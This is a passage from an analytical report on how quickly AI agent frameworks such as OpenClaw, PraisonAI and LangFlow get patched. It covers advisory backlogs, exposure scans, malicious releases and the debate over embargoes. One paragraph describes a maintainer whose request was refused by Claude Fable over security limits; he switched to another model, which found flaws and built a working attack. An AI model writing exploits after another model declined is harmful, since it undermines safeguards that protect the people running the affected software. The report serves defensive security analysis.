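where *a* is the number of records that arrive per day, *m* is the number GitHub can review per day, *p* is the share that go through the NVD first, and *d* is their average extra delay. With the researchers' values, the queue takes 1/(3.433 − 3.413), or 50 days, and the NVD delay adds 0.474 × 167, or about 79 days. The total of 129 days is much longer than the medians because a few records waited for years.

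If 90% of maintainers' fixes came with their own advisory, *p* would fall to 0.1 and the mean wait to about 67 days. The modeled queue has so little spare capacity that if arrivals rose by 1%, they would exceed the number of reviews and the queue would grow without limit. Readers should not take the 1% figure literally, because the researchers chose *m* to match the observed waits and did not measure how many records GitHub's staff could handle.

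Something similar did happen in 2026. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected the reviewed records again on 23 September for *Agents on the Patch Path* and found 10,492 from 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw was the largest single source, but it accounted for only 629 of the 2026 records. About 80% of that year's records came with a maintainer's own advisory, so most projects were already using the faster route.

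Even on that route, the median wait between a maintainer's advisory and GitHub's review rose from 0.4 days in January to 5.7 in May and 41.4 in September. The months must refer to when the records reached GitHub's main database, since an advisory first published in September could not have waited 41 days by the 23rd. These figures exclude records still in the queue, so they may understate the backlog.

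During the wait, the maintainer's advisory is already public. Attackers and developers who follow the project can read it, but developers who rely on Dependabot may get no alert for six weeks. GitHub's staff seem to review records roughly in order of arrival, so a critical flaw in an agent framework could wait behind minor ones.

Faster patching does not shorten this wait. Segal and colleagues identified 469 advisories with signs that an AI coding agent had worked on the fix or in the repository. Where the maintainers had published their own advisory, the median wait for these was 7.4 days, compared with 6.0 days for other advisories from the same months.

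### Fixed in the main code, missing from the release

An alert is also of little use if no release contains the fix. Maintainers usually write a patch for the main branch, the copy of the code where they develop the next version. If people still use an older series of releases, somebody has to backport the patch, which means adapting it to the older code.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched open-source projects of all kinds for patches that had never made this second step. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says he found fixes for serious flaws in the main branches of well-known projects but not in their latest releases. The maintainers had often put the advisory's number in the description of the change, which made the gaps easy for him to find and would make them easy for an attacker to find too.

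Nisimi mostly blames how projects organise their work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and in a small team they tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

He says his scans have produced results "in the thousands". It is unclear how many of these are confirmed, exploitable flaws. Every patch is also missing from releases for a while after it is merged, so a useful count would separate patches awaiting the next release from those the maintainers forgot.

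A scanner that compares version numbers can miss a flaw or report one that has already been fixed. If an advisory lists a release as fixed but the maintainers accidentally left out the patch, the scanner will report that release as safe. If a Linux distributor such as Debian has added the patch to its own package of an older version, a scanner that uses only the original project's version numbers may still report the flaw. Confirming that a release is fixed requires checking whether its code contains the patch.

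### Fast updates and malicious releases

Installing new versions quickly brings in fixes sooner, but a new version may itself be the attack. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Its maintainers patched the MCP command flaw, which was a good reason to update. But in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, and in an attack of this kind, the developers who install new releases soonest are the most exposed.

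The unauthorised Cline release described earlier spread in the same way. Far larger attacks have hit software in general. Orca Security reports that one campaign in npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, affected more than 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads and exposed 14,000 secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, from 487 organisations.

Many organisations would receive such a release almost at once. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations were using some outside libraries within a day of their release. According to Toomey's *Key learnings from the 2026 State of DevSecOps study*, the study covered tens of thousands of applications. It does not report separately on language-model-based software.

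As a compromise, a developer can set a waiting period so that the package manager or update tool ignores any version younger than, say, seven days. If someone discovers during that week that the release is malicious, the registry can remove it before the developer's tools install it. Cline's developers replaced the unauthorised release after about eight hours, so even a one-day wait would have prevented its installation.

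However, a fixed wait delays good releases as much as bad ones. An extra week matters little for a project that takes months to update anyway, but it could be the most dangerous week if attackers are already using the flaw.

Developers can get security fixes sooner by letting them skip the wait, but the update tool then has to identify which releases are security fixes. GitHub's backlog makes that harder. If the review takes 41 days, a tool that relies on reviewed advisories will treat an urgent fix as an ordinary update and hold it for the full week. The tool could rely on the release notes instead, but an attacker who publishes a malicious version can also describe it as an urgent security fix. It is safer for a person to read the maintainer's advisory and compare the new code with the old before making an exception.

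Waiting also depends on someone else examining the release in the meantime. Security companies and researchers can do this without installing it on a working system, so early users don't have to be harmed before a problem is found. But waiting offers little protection against malicious code that stays inactive for longer than the wait, or against a bad release of a package so obscure that nobody examines it.

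## How long do running installations stay exposed?

A seven-day wait is short compared with how long many operators take to install a fix even when they aren't delaying it on purpose. According to Lbath and colleagues, Verizon reported that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They also cite an earlier study of companies, which found that a patch for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Both figures describe software in general.

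### Why operators update late

Someone usually has to install a new version of an agent or inference server and then restart it, whereas a web browser downloads its own updates. Many operators also pin versions, writing an exact version number into the installation file so that every copy behaves the same way. A pinned installation stays on the old version, even when rebuilt, until someone edits that number.

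Pinning a version is a reasonable response to updates that break things. LangChain's fix for CVE-2025-68664 could break programs that relied on the old default settings, so a careful operator would test it before upgrading and might put that off. Other installations have nobody to test updates, for example when someone tries an agent on a rented server for an afternoon, loses interest and leaves the server running.

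Operators may also fail to connect a warning with the software they run. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), Clawdbot changed its name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw two days later. Someone who had installed Clawdbot earlier that month could easily have read a warning about OpenClaw without realising that it applied to them.

A scanner that searches for CVE numbers doesn't help until a flaw has been assigned one. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, as saying that GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. In the meantime, he has to publish his fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes.

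### Reachable, unpatched and exploitable

An installation is reachable if a stranger can connect to it over the internet, unpatched if its version contains the flaw, and exploitable if an attacker could use the flaw against it. Reports about OpenClaw in early 2026 often mixed these up.

CVE-2026-25253 shows the difference between being reachable by strangers and being open to attack. HEAL Security describes it as a flaw that lets an attacker steal the user's login token, and with it control of the agent, if the user clicks a malicious link. The fix came out on 29 January. Because the attack goes through the user's browser, it may also work on an installation that strangers can't reach, while even a reachable installation is safe from this attack until its user clicks the link.

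Security companies counted OpenClaw installations several times in the following weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Web pages titled with one of the two older names | 21,639 |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | Web pages titled with any of the three names | 17,470 |
| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Control panels open to the internet | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
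| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Installations open to the internet | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | OpenClaw on four network ports | 63,070 |

The January count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which reports that the number had grown from about 1,000 in under a week. Most of these installations required a token before a visitor could see or do anything, so a stranger who found one would usually have got no further than a login page. The search left out the new name, so it would have missed installations whose pages already used it.

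Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) calls all of the roughly 17,500 installations it found vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, although its search matched only page titles. About 91% of the titles used one of OpenClaw's older names, which is rough evidence of an old version because the new name and the fix appeared on the same day. Some of the other 9% had probably installed the fix.

SecurityScorecard's scan found 40,214 OpenClaw installations sharing 28,663 addresses, according to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*. Of these, the researchers flagged 12,812 as open to an attack that runs code on the machine. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* uses the number of installations in its title and the number of addresses in its text.

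SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that 63% of the installations were exploitable. But 12,812 is only 32% of the installations, or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must be based on a different count. The researchers also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

HEAL Security reports that 78% of the installations in this scan still had an older name, while Hunt.io reported 91% a week earlier. Over the same week, the number of installations with an older name rose from about 16,000 to at least 22,000. The two companies probably searched in different ways, in which case the percentages are weak evidence of how quickly operators updated.

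The apparent fall by the end of March is also doubtful. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and credits operators with a 53% reduction. The query behind the lower count covered only four ports, the numbered channels on which a program accepts connections, and nearly all the results were on OpenClaw's usual port, 18789. In Hunt.io's data from February, only 47% of the installations used that port, and most of the others used the standard ports for websites.

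If the mix was still the same in March, the full count would have barely fallen, to about 133,000. But the mix may well have changed, since some operators responded to the warnings. A second count using the February method would show whether the total fell.

CyberDesserts is right, though, that the count could fall without operators updating, since closing the port removes an installation from the count but leaves the old version running with the same permissions. Thousands of the machines in the March scan also ran database software, so an attacker who took over the agent might find more than the agent's own data. On the same day, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, although other programs use that port too.

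### The first probe of PraisonAI

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, included an older web server whose code switched off the login check. Anyone who could connect to this server could list the operator's agents and start the workflow set up for them (The Hacker News, 2026). The harm depended on what that workflow could do, but at the least, a stranger could run up the operator's bill with a model provider.

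The maintainers' advisory became public at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026, and version 4.6.34 contains the fix. The security company Sysdig recorded the first request aimed at the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes later, at 17:40. It came from a scanner that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" and made two passes eight minutes apart, with about 70 requests in each. In the first pass, the scanner tried pages and files that many websites expose by accident. In the second, it looked for agent software, including PraisonAI.

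One request, sent without logging in, was for the list of agents. A vulnerable server returns the list, so whoever ran the scanner could learn which servers to come back to. Sysdig saw no request to start a workflow. The request for the list is closer to checking whether a server is vulnerable than to breaking in, but it does bypass the login check, so The Hacker News can fairly call it an attempt to exploit the flaw.

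The probe still came well before the usual warnings. In May, GitHub took a median of 5.7 days to review a maintainer's advisory, so a developer who relied on Dependabot would typically have received an alert several days too late.

Sysdig concludes that any project whose default settings require no login should expect attacks within hours of disclosure. One scanner is weak evidence for such a broad rule, and Sysdig sells protection against these attacks, but there are similar cases. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) lists a flaw in LangFlow, CVE-2026-33017, that was first attacked 20 hours after disclosure. For a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python programs, the first attempt came nine hours after the advisory, before anyone had published a working attack.

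### How many operators could have updated in time?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that half of the installations that are still unpatched update in every period of *h* days. After *t* days, the share without the fix is

0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Lbath and colleagues give two possible values for *h*, the time until half of the vulnerable machines have the fix. In older studies of other software, this took 27 days when the fix installed itself silently and 41 days when users had to install it.

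| Time since the fixed release | Unpatched if half update every 27 days | Unpatched if half update every 41 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 44 minutes (PraisonAI's first probe) | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 20 hours (the LangFlow flaw) | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| 30 days (Project Zero's allowance for users) | 46% | 60% |
| 90 days | 10% | 22% |

Automatic updates make almost no difference on the first day. For 90% of LangFlow's installations to have had the fix within 20 hours, half of those still unpatched would have had to update every six hours. Automatic updates help more later, shortening the average wait for the fix from 59 days to 39 and leaving fewer than half as many installations unpatched after 90 days.

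These percentages are illustrations and do not describe PraisonAI or LangFlow. The two half-lives come from studies published in 2009 and 2015, and the OpenClaw scans are too inconsistent to give a better estimate. The formula assumes that the remaining operators keep updating at the same rate. Attentive operators probably update within days and the owners of forgotten test servers never do, so the true share still unpatched after 90 days could be well above 22% for software that many people try once and abandon.

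### Are attacks coming sooner?

Lbath and colleagues find no clear sign that attackers have become faster across all software, although PraisonAI's four hours and LangFlow's 20 hours suggest that they have. The study uses the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of their CVE record.

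In 2026, published attack code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

Figures from the security company Mandiant seem to suggest the opposite. The average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Madhavapeddy takes the negative number to mean that attacks now come before the patch. That is true on average, but a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero even if most attacks still follow the patch. Lbath and colleagues point out that the fall to five days happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

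Experiments show that much faster attacks are possible. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using information that was public when each release came out.

These findings are compatible because they record different events. An experiment shows what a model can do when researchers test it, whether or not any criminal has tried it. A probe shows that somebody checked for a flaw. CISA requires evidence of an attack before it adds a flaw to its catalogue, and the single request to PraisonAI's agent list would probably not qualify. If an attacker later used such a list to take over someone's hobby server, the owner might never notice or report it.

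The catalogue's dates are also too coarse to show the faster attacks that people worry about. CISA has to learn of an attack and confirm it before listing the flaw, so if attackers needed four hours instead of two days, the median might hardly change. The median also covers all kinds of software, so a handful of agent tools have little effect on it.

Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the steady numbers. Defenders may have handled many more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using language models on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues record. The records don't show which explanation is right. They are fairly good evidence against a dramatic change across all software so far, but they show little about what happens to a small agent framework on the day its advisory is published.

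### The argument over embargoes

Maintainers may gain less from keeping a flaw secret if attackers can start from very little information. Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reached this conclusion after fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library. Someone had found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it privately in August 2026.

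Madhavapeddy pointed his AI agent at the affected code before studying the proposed fix in detail, and told it what sort of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, another company's model, found several related flaws. His agent then built a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He made the fix public so more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack.

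He argues that an embargo keeps the details of a flaw secret, but that an agent now needs only a hint about where to look. A question on a mailing list or an odd code change could be enough.

The requests to his website are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. They came after a public fix, so they are a reason to develop fixes in private, as many maintainers already knew. Path traversal probes are also common on the web, so the timing may be partly a coincidence.

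Madhavapeddy's experiment comes closer to testing what a hint can do, although the hint was generous. The agent was given the right code and the right type of flaw, whereas an outsider who had heard only that cohttp had a security problem would have had much more to search. He also cites a 2024 test in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. A CVE description is much more detailed than a rumour, so details still mattered a lot, at least in that test.

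Maintainers had been discussing the same question on the oss-security mailing list since April. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the discussion. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret.

Stanley gave practical reasons the next day. His team had so many private reports that it was accidentally breaking embargoes. Developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with fixes, and the companies that run those services might train later models on those details. A public report would also let the whole community help, whereas an embargo leaves the work to a few tired specialists.

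He also passed on objections from colleagues. Some AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data. Even without such a promise, new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days. And searching with a language model takes time and money, so someone else who could find a flaw won't necessarily find it soon.

Other participants went further than Stanley. Jacob Bachmeyer wrote that people should treat flaws found with language models as already public, and Willy Tarreau replied that he was increasingly doing so. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed others who seemed to agree, including the Linux kernel developers and the maintainers of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses.

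The sharpest objection came from ROI AI, a company that finds flaws. It had reported a dozen problems to OpenStack and said that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. One was serious, and after OpenStack made it public, the company wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. It accepted that developers might work publicly on a change as long as they left out sensitive details. Bachmeyer replied that a security team at Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports.

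ROI AI has a commercial interest in how maintainers treat its findings, but the objection is serious. A finder who expects a private report to become public may sell the flaw or keep quiet about it instead. Secrecy also offers less protection in a project like Samba, where duplicate reports are common, than in a project that has never had duplicates.

The PHP flaw mentioned earlier shows how much harm either choice can do. Willison reproduces a timeline from the company Wiz, whose researchers reported the flaw on 24 August after confirming that it let strangers run code on sites built with WordPress and Drupal. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October. Lbath and colleagues note that attempts to exploit the flaw began before the embargo ended.

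Secrecy therefore partly failed. But if Wiz had published in August, any attacker could have learned about a flaw in a large share of the world's websites weeks before a fix existed. The 28 days before the acknowledgement look like the easiest delay to shorten, and a faster first reply would have helped whether or not embargoes are a good idea.

As a compromise, Stanley continued to tell colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful with public AI services when they did keep a flaw secret. This advice seems sensible for a flaw that does little harm or that several people have already found, but the case for a short embargo is still strong when a flaw is severe and has been reported only once.

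### Protection that works before the patch

An embargo affects only the period before the fix is released, and almost every installation is still unpatched at release. Maintainers can reduce the harm from late updates by making the software safer to run when it is out of date.

A safe default setting takes very little effort and can protect even installations whose operators never update. If PraisonAI's old server had required a login from the start, the scanner's request would have failed on every installation, and this flaw would not have needed a patch.

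Operators can override a default, though, and OpenClaw's case is hard to interpret because reports disagree about its default setting. Censys says that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while SiliconANGLE, reporting on SecurityScorecard's scan, says that it accepts them from anywhere. Internet scans can't easily show which is right, because a home router normally blocks incoming connections even if the program would accept them.

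Hunt.io found that 98.6% of a sample of 2,500 addresses belonged to hosting and cloud companies. The owner of a rented server always connects remotely, so a program that accepts only local connections is inconvenient. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel, but opening the port is quicker. If Censys is right that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, tens of thousands of operators changed that setting. Most kept the login token, perhaps because turning it off would have saved them little trouble. Users seem more likely to keep a default that doesn't interfere with how they use the software.

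Automatic updates have better evidence, which Lbath and colleagues rate as moderate, mainly because of the 27- and 41-day figures used above. They also cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and only 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. Many operators probably fear a higher risk of breakage than this, although a program can build correctly and still misbehave.

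Not every project can offer automatic updates. Madhavapeddy contrasts Google, which can send small fixes straight to Chrome users, with OCaml's maintainers, who don't control the machines on which their code runs. An application like OpenClaw can add an updater more easily than a library like LangChain, which reaches users inside other people's software. An updater also delivers a malicious release as quickly as a good one, so a project that adds one has to protect its publishing tokens better than Cline did.

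Isolation can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has reported yet, which neither a patch nor an updater can do. An agent's operator can put the gateway behind a tunnel, keep the agent off machines that hold databases, and give it passwords that grant only the access it needs. Nvidia's NemoClaw, which CyberDesserts describes as a security layer for companies that use OpenClaw, confines the agent and controls its network connections.

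Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for dividing software into separate compartments as moderate, largely because of Chrome's Site Isolation. They rate the evidence for restricting permissions and for isolating machines that can't receive updates as weak, because they found advice but no measured results. None of the studies they reviewed tested any of these defences against an attacker using a language model.

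Even with better testing, a tunnel would protect an agent only partly. It keeps strangers from connecting to the gateway, but it doesn't stop hostile emails, because the agent fetches them itself.
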